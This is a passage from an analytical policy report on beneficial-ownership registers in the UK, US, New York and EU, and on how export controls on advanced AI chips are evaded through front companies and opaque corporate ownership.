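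Advani and colleagues reply that a child who owns shares in a foreign company directly gets no such automatic privacy. The register already lets owners hide their details if disclosure would put them at serious risk of violence or intimidation, and fewer than 30 seem to have done so by 2023. They would make that protection available to anyone in a trust and publish the details of those who don't qualify. Their proposal addresses the worry about vulnerable people better than blanket secrecy does, since wealth held through a trust is no more inherently private than wealth held in shares. But it doesn't address the complaint of people who gave their details under a promise of confidentiality.

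The government settled on access by application. Since 28 February 2025 settlors and beneficiaries have been able to ask Companies House to protect their details, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *The Register of Overseas Entities*. Since 31 August 2025 anyone has been able to apply to see details that are not protected. An applicant who asks about a single company does not normally have to give a reason, but one who wants information about several companies, or about a child, must show a "legitimate interest", such as an investigation into money laundering.

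At first an applicant also had to state the name of the trust, which the public register did not show. So a journalist who had traced the London house to Cedar could not ask who was behind the trust without already knowing its name. New regulations removed this requirement on 9 July 2026, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Register of Overseas Entities* (2026). They also allow Companies House to withhold a child's details and release the rest. Previously, one child among the beneficiaries could block access to all the details, so Marta's choice of beneficiaries would have protected her too.

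Applying for trust details works for someone who already suspects a particular company. It is much less useful for finding suspicious patterns, which is how outsiders exposed many of the false entries on the UK company register. Companies House charges £55 for each foreign company in a request that covers several, so the trust details of the 5,800 companies that had declared a trustee by August 2023 would cost £319,000. The applicant would still need to show a legitimate interest in them. Transparency International UK had asked for access to the full data set for this reason.

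The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the tax authority's trust register to all foreign trusts that hold UK land, regardless of when they acquired it. That should give the government trust details for the 17,000 properties where no agency had them, though the public will still have to apply to see them. Baroness Hodge, a longtime campaigner for open registers, is leading a wider review of asset ownership that will consider how all parts of government treat trusts.

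## The US ownership register, its withdrawal and the choice of jurisdiction

The American orders on cash home purchases applied in only 21 counties, but the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, was meant to cover most small companies nationwide. *Corporate Transparency Wave* (2024), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, reports that a New York legislative committee had complained that forming a limited liability company (LLC) in the United States required less information than getting a library card. Congress passed the Act in a defence bill, over President Trump's veto. In his second term, Trump's Treasury has exempted nearly every company the Act covered.

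### Who had to report

The Act required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of a company or had "substantial control" over it. Those with substantial control included senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove them, and anyone who made important decisions about the business. Shares, options, convertible debt and any "understanding" used to establish ownership all counted as ownership.

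As written, these definitions dealt well with nominees. The Act excluded anyone who merely acted as another person's nominee from the definition of beneficial owner, so Alder Ltd would have had to report Marta Kovac, not Paul Reyes, as its owner. But the company certified the truth of its own report, so Marta could still name Paul if she was willing to lie.

A company gave each owner's name, date of birth and home address, and the number and image of an identity document. It had 30 days to report any change. People with stakes in many companies could get a FinCEN identifier, a personal number to use in every report, much like the code that UK directors now have. The database was open to law enforcement and other authorised users, but not to the public.

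### Exempt companies in the middle of a chain

The Act had 23 exemptions, mostly for organisations that another authority already supervised, such as banks, insurers and companies with registered securities. One covered large operating companies, meaning those with more than 20 full-time employees in the US, more than $5 million in US sales and an American office. Another covered subsidiaries that certain exempt companies wholly owned or controlled.

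Suppose Marta owns Elm Foods, a private wholesaler with 25 employees and $6 million in sales, and Elm owns another company, Alder. Elm is exempt because of its size, and Alder is exempt because Elm owns it, so neither company has to name Marta. If Elm were a bank, a regulator would know who owned it, but nobody collects that information about a private wholesaler.

Few people would buy a business with 25 staff just to hide, because hiring Paul is much cheaper. The exemption mainly helps someone who already has such a business. Lawmakers could close this gap by exempting a company only if an official already knows which human owns it.

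Exempt companies did not have to file anything under the federal Act, so FinCEN could not easily tell an exempt company from one that was ignoring the law. New York's version requires exempt companies to declare their exemption under penalty of perjury.

### The court cases and the March 2025 rule

Reporting began on 1 January 2024, and existing companies had a year to file. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) describes the litigation that followed. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 23 January 2025, but by then a second Texas judge had issued a similar one. The second judge put that order on hold on 18 February during the government's appeal, and FinCEN gave most companies until 21 March to file.

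Judges in Alabama and Michigan protected the plaintiffs in two smaller cases, but no nationwide court order was delaying the register any longer. The Treasury nevertheless announced on 2 March that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or American companies. On 26 March FinCEN exempted all US-formed companies through an interim rule that took effect before the public could comment.

Congress had allowed the Treasury Secretary to exempt further classes of company if their reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security had to agree in writing, and did. Critics doubt that this power extends to exempting nearly everyone the Act covered. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* cites a rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only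 things similar to those listed. It also points out that the exemption contradicts what Congress found when it passed the Act.

### Compliance costs and privacy

FinCEN had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion worth of labour on their first reports in the first year. That averages about $680 for each of 32 million companies, but FinCEN assumed the work would take 90 minutes for a company with a simple ownership structure and almost 11 hours for one with a complex structure. It later estimated that a first report would cost a foreign company between $82 and $2,593.

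The benefits are harder to judge, because FinCEN never managed to measure them and concedes that its estimates were partly speculative. Opponents could reasonably object that millions of honest owners would bear a definite cost for an unknown gain, especially when a criminal could name a stand-in. A false report does at least expose the filer to prosecution, and $82 is a small expense for a business. But the register did not last long enough for anyone to learn whether it would help investigators.

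Opponents also object on privacy grounds, regardless of cost. The Center for Individual Rights argues in *Firestone v. Yellen*, a challenge by small businesses in Oregon, that compulsory reports amount to illegal searches of private business records. In *Treasury to End Dragnet Data Collection Under the Corporate Transparency Act*, the National Taxpayers Union Foundation welcomes the reversal as a gain for privacy. A closed database keeps owners' details from the public, but the government still holds their home addresses and passport images, which hackers might steal.

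In January 2026 just over 100 business associations asked the Treasury to destroy the records of companies that no longer had to report, according to The Tax Adviser's *Businesses urge Treasury to destroy BOI data and finalize exemption*. They had a point, because records that nobody updates become less useful every year, while a leak would still do almost as much harm. But an investigator looking into a fraud from 2024 may need to know who owned the company then. FinCEN estimates that companies had already incurred about 40% of the expected first-year costs, roughly $9 billion, nearly all of it on reports that it now intends to delete.

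### Who must report in late 2026

FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) made the exemptions permanent on 14 August 2026. About 20,000 foreign companies remain covered, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. That is less than 0.1% of the 32 million companies originally covered. The table omits the other exemptions.

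| Where the company was formed | Owner | Original rule | Rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American or foreign | Report the owner | No report |
| Abroad, but registered to do business in a US state | Foreign | Report the owner | Report the owner |
| Abroad, but registered to do business in a US state | American | Report the owner | Owner exempt |
| Abroad and not registered in any US state | American or foreign | Not covered | Not covered |

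FinCEN justifies keeping the requirement for foreign companies by saying they pose a higher risk, and cites Iran's use of shell companies to evade sanctions. But the duty to report depends first on where the company was formed, which the person hiding behind it can choose. If Marta is not American, she must report her ownership of a Cypriot company that registers in New York. She can avoid this by forming the company in Delaware instead.

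FinCEN admits that the exemptions could lead to evasion, but it expects banks to limit it, because they must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account. But a company that only holds a building may not need an American account, and in the email experiments, banks barely distinguished risky companies from safe ones. FinCEN must also revise the banks' rule to fit the narrower register, according to Bisanz and colleagues.

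The August announcement also covered data that companies had already filed. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN will delete information about anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because the record includes a US passport or driver's licence. It plans to go through the database only once, and will not delete anything filed after 10 February 2027.

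On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules and stop the deletion. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) lists Delaware and Nevada among them, although both are well known as places where outsiders form companies. The states argue that FinCEN exceeded its powers and skipped required steps, and that deletion would break federal record-keeping rules. The Act requires FinCEN to keep a reporting company's information for at least five years after the company ceases to exist, but the Treasury could reply that an exempt company is no longer a reporting company.

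The exemptions remain in force while the case continues. The law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. If the states win, American companies may have to report again, so policy on the register could change direction for a third time. The Act has remained law throughout, which shows that an identity rule can lose almost all its effect without being repealed.

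### New York's LLC Transparency Act

New York enacted its own LLC Transparency Act in December 2023. The original version would have created a public database of owners' names, but a March 2024 amendment limited access to officials with a legitimate need, unless the owner consents or a court orders disclosure. The law firm Pillsbury describes New York as the only state to have enacted a law modeled on the federal one. A California bill with public access and no exemptions passed the state Senate in May 2024 but did not become law.

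The New York law took its definition of a reporting company from the federal Act, so when FinCEN narrowed the federal definition in March 2025, it unintentionally narrowed New York's too. The state legislature passed a bill to restore the wider scope, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December 2025, objecting that its additional requirements were not in the state's interest.

As a result, the law took effect on 1 January 2026 only for LLCs formed outside the United States and authorised to do business in New York. Companies authorised before that date have until 31 December 2026 to file, and newer ones have 30 days. Neither group has to name owners who are US citizens. Sidley's *New York LLC Transparency Act Took Effect January 1, 2026* (2026) notes that the state has not explained which types of foreign company count as an LLC.

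The penalties would be serious for a company that wanted to keep operating. New York can suspend its right to do business there after a missed filing and a warning, fine it up to $500 a day, and in some cases have it dissolved. But the penalties do not matter to Marta if she uses a Delaware company. New York could have avoided this by copying the federal definition into its own law instead of referring to it.

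### The EU ruling against open access

In the European Union, judges limited who could see the registers but left the duty to report in place. A 2018 directive had required member states to let any member of the public see each beneficial owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and size of stake in the company. Two challenges came from Luxembourg, and in one a businessman argued that publication would put him and his family at risk of kidnapping when he travelled to unstable countries.

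The EU Court of Justice struck down the public-access provision on 22 November 2022. It held that open access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and personal data protection, because anyone could use the register to build a picture of a person's wealth and keep or share it. The court accepted that fighting money laundering can justify serious intrusions, but ruled that opening the register to the entire public was not strictly necessary, even if governments found it difficult to define who had a legitimate interest in seeing it.

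Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly closed their registers to the public. The court had said that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. A 2024 directive now gives them, academics and some others a right of access, and member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law.

The new rules address part of the privacy complaint and still let a reporter investigate a suspicious company, but they are less suited to bulk searches like those Global Witness ran on the UK register. Police and tax authorities kept their access throughout, so the ruling mainly affected people outside government.

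### Bank deposits after new disclosure rules

People who want secrecy can move to a country that never adopted a rule, without waiting for a government or court to weaken it elsewhere. The consequences of being caught also depend on the country. In 2024 a court in Panama acquitted every defendant in a major trial over the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. Butler (2026) reports in *10 years after the Panama Papers* that Germany charged the firm's co-founder Jürgen Mossack in 2026.

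The best measurements of such moves come from banking. From 2009 the G20 group of large economies pressed tax havens to sign treaties under which they would hand over bank information when another country's tax authority asked for it. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied the results in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), using unpublished figures on how much the residents of each country held in each haven's banks. Because the havens signed treaties with different countries at different times, the researchers could compare French deposits in Switzerland, for example, before and after France and Switzerland had a treaty. Their basic model is

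ln(*D*ᵢⱼₜ) = *β* × *Treaty*ᵢⱼₜ + *γ*ᵢⱼ + *θ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *D* is the amount that residents of country *i* hold in deposits in haven *j* in quarter *t*, and *Treaty* equals 1 once *i* and *j* have signed a treaty. As in the model of UK property purchases, the last three terms account for lasting differences, changes common to all, and error. The coefficient *β* is the approximate proportional change in deposits after a treaty.

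A treaty between a haven and a country reduced the deposits that the country's residents held in that haven by about 11%, but they don't seem to have brought the money home. Their deposits rose in havens that had not signed a treaty with their country. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that the treaties mostly moved deposits to the least cooperative havens.

Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, banks identify their foreign customers and report the accounts every year, and governments exchange the reports automatically. More than 100 jurisdictions joined, but the United States did not. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage (2020) found in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* that the standard reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by 11.5%, and they found signs that the United States was becoming an attractive destination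 for the money.

The two estimates are close, but the rules, countries and periods differ, so they don't show that the reforms worked equally well. An 11.5% fall in deposits also doesn't mean 11.5% less tax evasion, because many people hold foreign accounts legally. Together the studies are good evidence that partial coverage moves some money elsewhere, but much weaker evidence of how much.

### Luxembourg companies and the 2019 UK tax change

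Owners of UK commercial property had a similar choice, although their motive was tax. From April 2019 the UK taxed foreign owners on their gains from selling such property, or from selling a company whose value came mainly from UK land. The UK's treaty with Luxembourg at the time prevented it from taxing gains on these company sales when the seller was a Luxembourg company. Ownership then shifted towards Luxembourg companies, until a new treaty allowed the UK to tax those gains in 2024.

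An office block in London can't move, so owners changed only the country through which they held it. The shift shows that owners will choose a different jurisdiction when one rule makes it worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about secrecy than the bank studies, because Luxembourg discloses more about its companies than many havens do and already attracted property funds for other reasons.

### Separating relocation from a real fall in hiding

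Suppose recorded deposits in one haven fall by $11 million after a treaty. If owners moved $6 million to other havens and put another $3 million in the name of a Panamanian company without moving it, only $2 million has stopped being hidden. Banking statistics usually count that $3 million as Panamanian money, so this layering can look like a withdrawal.

Relocation can also distort the comparison. If two havens each hold $100 million, only one signs a treaty, and $10 million moves from the signatory to the other, they then hold $90 million and $110 million. A researcher who uses the other haven to estimate what would have happened without the treaty would report a fall of $20 million, even though all the money is still hidden. If the same $10 million spread across 30 havens, each would gain about $330,000, which is easy to miss.

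A study therefore has to add up the money in all the likely destinations, including places outside the rule and other assets such as property. Ideally, it would also follow the same owners over time, using leaked files or tax records. If hiding has declined, some of the missing wealth should appear on the owners' tax returns at home. A closed account is not enough to show a decline, because its owner may have bought gold or given the money to a relative.

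Researchers could ask the same question about the American exemptions by checking whether foreign owners have switched to US-formed companies since March 2025. The reports filed in 2024 would be the natural baseline, because they show which American companies already had foreign owners. The planned deletion would remove much of that baseline, because it covers information about US companies as well as US individuals.

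## Companies that bought restricted AI chips

An American company no longer has to tell FinCEN who owns it, but exporters of advanced AI chips must still find out who is buying them. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to send such chips to China. People trying to get them there without a licence have used front companies, false destinations and subsidiaries whose names don't show that they have a Chinese parent.

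### What a chip seller has to know

A seller has to know where the chips are going, who will use them and who owns the buyer. Companies on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist, need a licence for controlled American technology wherever they are. So does any company importing advanced chips if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A seller breaks the law by going ahead with "knowledge" of a forbidden buyer or use, which in export law includes ignoring a high probability of either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs these controls, lists red flags in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. It added to the list in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. One long-standing red flag is an order that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business.

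The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, adds to these duties. Exporters and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Whether a sale to Malaysia needs a licence therefore depends on who is at the top of the buyer's ownership chain.

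The US government still bars Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell and Rubin series, from China. In 2026 it loosened the ban on a less powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the sales, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department decides on H200 licences case by case. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, reports that nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips were approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Not all approved chips are necessarily delivered. Beijing is reportedly reluctant to let companies buy H200s, and Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, was still describing Nvidia's first shipments in September. The licences also change what an evader has to hide. Someone evading the Blackwell ban only has to conceal that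 the chips are going to China, but someone evading the H200 rules may have to conceal who the buyer is, because a chip may be allowed into China but forbidden to that buyer.

### Four prosecutions

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) covers four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Prosecutors have charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. The charges against the other nine remain allegations.

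| Case | What prosecutors allege | Amount in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | A supposed property company bought chips and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89m |
| Hao Global, Texas | A shell company with almost no assets exported chips labelled as adapter modules and computer servers | $160m |
| Supermicro, a server maker | Three men affiliated with the company sold servers to a Southeast Asian intermediary, which forwarded some to China | $510m |
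| Earthmade Computer, California | The firm shipped servers to China through Kuala Lumpur | $300m |

These amounts add up to the reported $974 million, but they measure different things. The Janford figure is money that arrived from China, not the value of the chips. In the Earthmade case, prosecutors traced $176 million in wire payments for $300 million worth of servers. The Supermicro case makes up more than half of the total, and its share would be far larger if the total included all $2.5 billion of servers that the intermediary allegedly bought.

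In each case, according to Faisal, American suppliers sold the chips in ordinary sales, and the chips left legal channels only later, through resellers and brokers. The buyer named in the paperwork never took delivery. A supplier who verified that buyer's identity would usually have found a real company with real directors.

### Janford Realtor, step by step

The oldest and best-documented case involves four people who lived in the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) sets out the charges against them. Two of the four, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled Janford Realtor LLC, a Tampa company that never handled a property deal despite its name.

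Prosecutors say that Ho, Li and a third defendant, Jing Chen, looked for customers in China who wanted Nvidia chips, then placed the orders through Janford and a second American company, which the indictment does not name (Fortune, 2025). The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The group allegedly falsified paperwork, drew up fake contracts and lied about where the chips were going. None of them applied for a licence. Between October 2024 and January 2025 they sent 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, to China in two shipments.

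Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips and one of 50 separate H200s. The Justice Department credited its partners at Homeland Security Investigations, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and BIS, but didn't explain in its announcement what first alerted them. The tip could have come from a bank that noticed $3.89 million arriving from China, a customs officer or an informant, so it's unclear which check worked. The alleged conspirators began in September 2023 and completed two exports before anyone stopped them.

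An ownership register would not have exposed Janford. Under the Corporate Transparency Act as Congress passed it, the company would have had to name Ho and Li, and its filing would have been accurate. The customers in China owned no part of the company. They fit the other half of FATF's definition, the people "on whose behalf a transaction is being conducted", and a register of shareholders does not record them.

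The best clue was Janford's name, which suggested an estate agent, a business that doesn't normally need AI chips. A phone call about its data centre might have raised doubts. But the seller closest to Janford was Raymond, and prosecutors say he knew what was going on. A know-your-customer duty is useless when the seller is complicit, as Companies House has found with complicit agents. Somebody further up the supply chain would have had to ask Raymond who his customers were.

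Public records can reveal a few schemes that prosecutions miss, because prosecutions reveal only the schemes that failed. C4ADS is a Washington non-profit that traces smuggling through public data. Its report *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, which the buyers placed with companies that had no credentials for the work.

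Kondi thinks these totals are almost certainly too low, because the analysts counted a chip only if a document named it. They would have missed a smuggler who wrote "computer parts" on the form. Global Witness's searches of the UK register had the same bias towards careless filers. The routes may also change, since India is not one of the five countries that now need a licence and brokers who have been using Malaysia have a reason to switch to India.

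### Megaspeed and the question of who controls it

The dispute over Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that traded under its own name, is about who controls it, whereas the Florida case involved an allegedly false destination. Kondi puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025 and cites press reports that it was the largest importer in Southeast Asia. Its ultimate beneficial owners form a "web" and may have ties to China.

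Before November 2026 an American exporter could generally send advanced chips to a Malaysian or Singaporean company without a licence. If the company's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, the exporter needed a licence, even if the chips never left Malaysia. The legality of much of the $4.6 billion could therefore have depended on whether the buyer had such a parent.

The United States added Inspur, a Chinese server maker, to its Entity List in March 2023 but did not list Inspur's California affiliate, now called Aivres. Aivres kept buying Nvidia chips and building them into servers. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation, traces those servers to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's affiliate in Malaysia.

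Speedmatrix's parent company is Megaspeed, in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and grew out of the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm. The Financial Times also connects Megaspeed to Century Huatong, another Chinese games company. Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, is reportedly married to an early investor in Century Huatong.

Someone who checks only one of these layers will find little to worry about. Aivres is a California company that is not on the blacklist, and Speedmatrix is a Malaysian company with an American supplier. The links to China appear only above Megaspeed, and those that Jeong describes concern the company's origins and an executive's family. They are reasons to ask who controls Megaspeed, but they don't prove who does, because a former subsidiary can become independent and a husband may invest in companies without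 running his wife's employer.

According to Jeong, Nvidia itself asks bulk buyers for at least three years of company records and proof that most of their executives and owners are not Chinese nationals. A new company has no such records, but one built on an older firm's overseas business might be able to use that firm's records. The nationality test only checks identity, so a company with five owners and executives can pass it with three non-Chinese passports, even if the other two people make every decision. Paul Reyes would also pass, regardless of whom he was working for.

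The claims about Megaspeed differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion of goods from Aivres in the year from December 2024 | Declared import values |
| High-performance chips were sitting in boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024, not installed in servers | A reported finding by BIS |
| Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China | C4ADS's reading of corporate data |
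| Many of the chips ended up in China | Unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times |
| 7Road belongs to the Chinese government | A letter from a US senator, Cotton (2025) |

Sources differ on the figures in the first row. C4ADS spreads $4.6 billion over 2022 to 2025, while the Financial Times assigns the same sum to a single year and a single supplier. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Deals can include undelivered chips, which may explain part of the gap.

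US officials treated the boxed chips as a sign that someone meant to send them on to China. That is possible, but a company waiting for a building or a power connection also keeps its chips in boxes. A second visit a few months later would have been more informative than the first.

A Chinese-linked company could also have a lawful reason to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips in Malaysia. Megaspeed rented computing power to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records, and American rules did not forbid such rentals at the time. A genuine cloud business with Chinese customers could have the same owners, supplier and import records as a front company for smugglers, so an investigator has to find the chips to tell them apart.

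Nvidia says it put Megaspeed and its affiliates on a blocklist in 2025 and stopped selling to them. Tom's Hardware reports that Bridge Data Centres, which housed some of Megaspeed's equipment, has removed the company as a tenant. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed got round the export rules. The Financial Times also reported that a senior figure in Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate under American sanctions, helped move chips into China. The group denies any part in smuggling.

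A seller may not be able to vet a large customer independently. A compliance officer would find it hard to refuse a customer worth billions, even if the seller's executives had no personal ties to it.

### American buyers with Chinese parents

Some buyers' Chinese owners are a matter of public record. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identifies two such buyers, Aivres and the San Jose data-centre company RiCloud AI. RiCloud's parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a college run by the Chinese military. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

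RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later a "preferred" partner with priority access to advanced chips. This is hard to reconcile with a demand for three years of records, unless Nvidia accepted the parent company's records or applies a different test to partners. Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about its background checks.

One of RiCloud's customers was Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer with a net income of $609,000 in 2025. It agreed to lease 300 servers for $120 million, or $400,000 each. Its data-centre commitments this year total between $488 million and $598 million, at least 800 times its 2025 net income. It made them after appointing Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, as its own chairman.

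A whisky importer that leases AI servers should raise the same question as an estate agent that buys AI chips. But Agencia announced its new business in a press release, which Janford's owners never did, and companies do move into whatever is attracting money. The shared chairman is a more useful warning sign, because a supplier can hardly be expected to check a customer independently when the same person chairs both the supplier's parent and the customer.

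A better ownership register would have added little, because anyone could already look up RiCloud's parent. Nvidia classifies the sales in its filings by the buyer's own location, so it counts them as American. The export rules on Chinese parents also don't cover these sales, because a sale from one California company to another is not an export. The rules apply only once somebody ships the chips abroad, and the Chinese-owned company itself must then check the next customer. The New York Times reported that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips.

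Kenyon, who advises compliance staff, says that most analysts just search for a customer's name on the official blacklists. Aivres would pass that check. It took its name after the Inspur companies in China were added to the Entity List, so a search for "Inspur" would no longer find it. The name change was legal. It was also easy to discover, but only for someone who looked at the company's history.

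Commerce may have missed similar signs when it approved buyers in China. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department licensed H200 sales to a firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the Entity List. This evidence is weaker than the CBS investigation, because firms move offices and a "link" could be anything from a majority stake to a former job. If the report is right, though, Commerce approved a buyer linked to its own blacklist, and could have demanded the shareholder list first.

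### The 50% affiliates rule

Commerce tried to extend the blacklist to companies like these with BIS's affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025. The rule covers any company in which listed companies together own a stake of at least 50%, directly or through other companies. Before that, a subsidiary of a listed company was free to buy unless BIS listed it too. The Treasury has long used a similar test for financial sanctions.

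The rule adds up the stakes of all listed owners, whereas an ownership register usually looks at each person's stake separately.

| Who owns the buyer | Combined listed stake | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed companies with 30% and 25% | 55% | Yes |
| One listed company with 49% | 49% | No |
| Two listed companies with 30% and 19%, and an unlisted associate with 6% | 49% | No |
| A holding company with 50%, half of which belongs to a listed company | 50% | Yes |

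In the last row, the rule treats the holding company as if it were on the list itself, so its whole 50% stake counts, not the 25% that multiplying the stakes would give. Adding another layer of companies therefore doesn't avoid the rule as long as each owner in the chain still holds half of the company below it.

The third row shows the easiest way to avoid the rule. The two listed owners from the first row sell 6% to someone who is not on the list, which reduces their combined stake from 55% to 49%. If the buyer is a friend who votes as they wish, they keep the same control. Transferring a small part of a stake to a nominee is therefore effective, while splitting it among listed companies is not. BIS treated a large minority stake as a red flag, which obliges the exporter to investigate further but does not by itself require a licence.

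The threshold also counts only ownership. If Marta Kovac were on the Entity List, the rule would not apply to Alder Ltd, because she directs it but holds no shares. An exporter must also find out what the stakes are before adding them up, which is difficult where the buyer's country has no register or keeps it closed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule for a year on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extra two months to the trade truce between the United States and China. So the rule exists but has no effect, much like the Corporate Transparency Act for American companies. FinCEN gave up most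 of its register largely because of the burden on business, whereas the affiliates rule became something to bargain with. A government that wants an identity rule to last has to expect pressure from both business and trade negotiations.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would have missed several of the buyers above. Ho and Li were not listed companies. RiCloud's parent has an address in Shenzhen, but nobody has reported that it is on the blacklist. The rule would cover Megaspeed only if listed companies held half its shares. The rule fits Inspur best, because Inspur's listed companies could no longer have bought through unlisted subsidiaries abroad. The effect on Aivres is less clear, because Nvidia sells to Aivres inside the United States.

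The separate test for advanced chips, which applies when a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in an embargoed country, is older than the affiliates rule. It doesn't depend on a blacklist, and it covers Yuxing. But a Chinese group can avoid this test too, by moving its head office to Singapore and persuading the seller that the move is real. Sellers will have to decide whether the people in the new office actually run the company.

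### Checking where the chip is

Because it is so hard to establish who controls a company, some lawmakers would rather track the chips themselves. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would have the Commerce Department require that advanced chips have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Exporters would also have to report chips found somewhere other than their intended location.

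One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. If the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* can be at most

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 km of it. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least about 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through optical fibre, where light is a third slower. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip is somewhere near Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, and not in Shenzhen. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the response, but can't make it seem closer by manipulating the network.

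Checking where the chips are does not require judging who controls a company, and it would have made the Florida scheme much riskier. The false destination on Janford's papers would have been little use once the chips failed to respond from Malaysia or Thailand. Location checks would also have helped with Megaspeed, because the ownership evidence could not show whether it was a cloud company or a smuggler.

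Location checks can also fail in ways similar to company registers. If someone copied the secret key out of a chip, a device left behind in Johor could respond in place of a chip that had gone to Shenzhen, just as Paul answers for Marta. Chipmakers can make the key difficult to copy, and copying it is much harder than hiring a director. It is simpler to keep the chip disconnected from the internet, so that it never responds.

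A chip's silence is weak evidence of smuggling, because chips also break or sit in storage. Suppose exporters have sent a million chips abroad, 1% of them are silent at any time for innocent reasons, and smugglers have taken 400, the number in the two completed Janford exports. Inspectors would have to look for about 10,400 silent chips, and only one in 26 would have been smuggled to China. They could improve those odds by starting with buyers whose chips all went silent at once. The boxed chips in Malaysia would have been silent too, and BIS would still have had to send someone to look at them.

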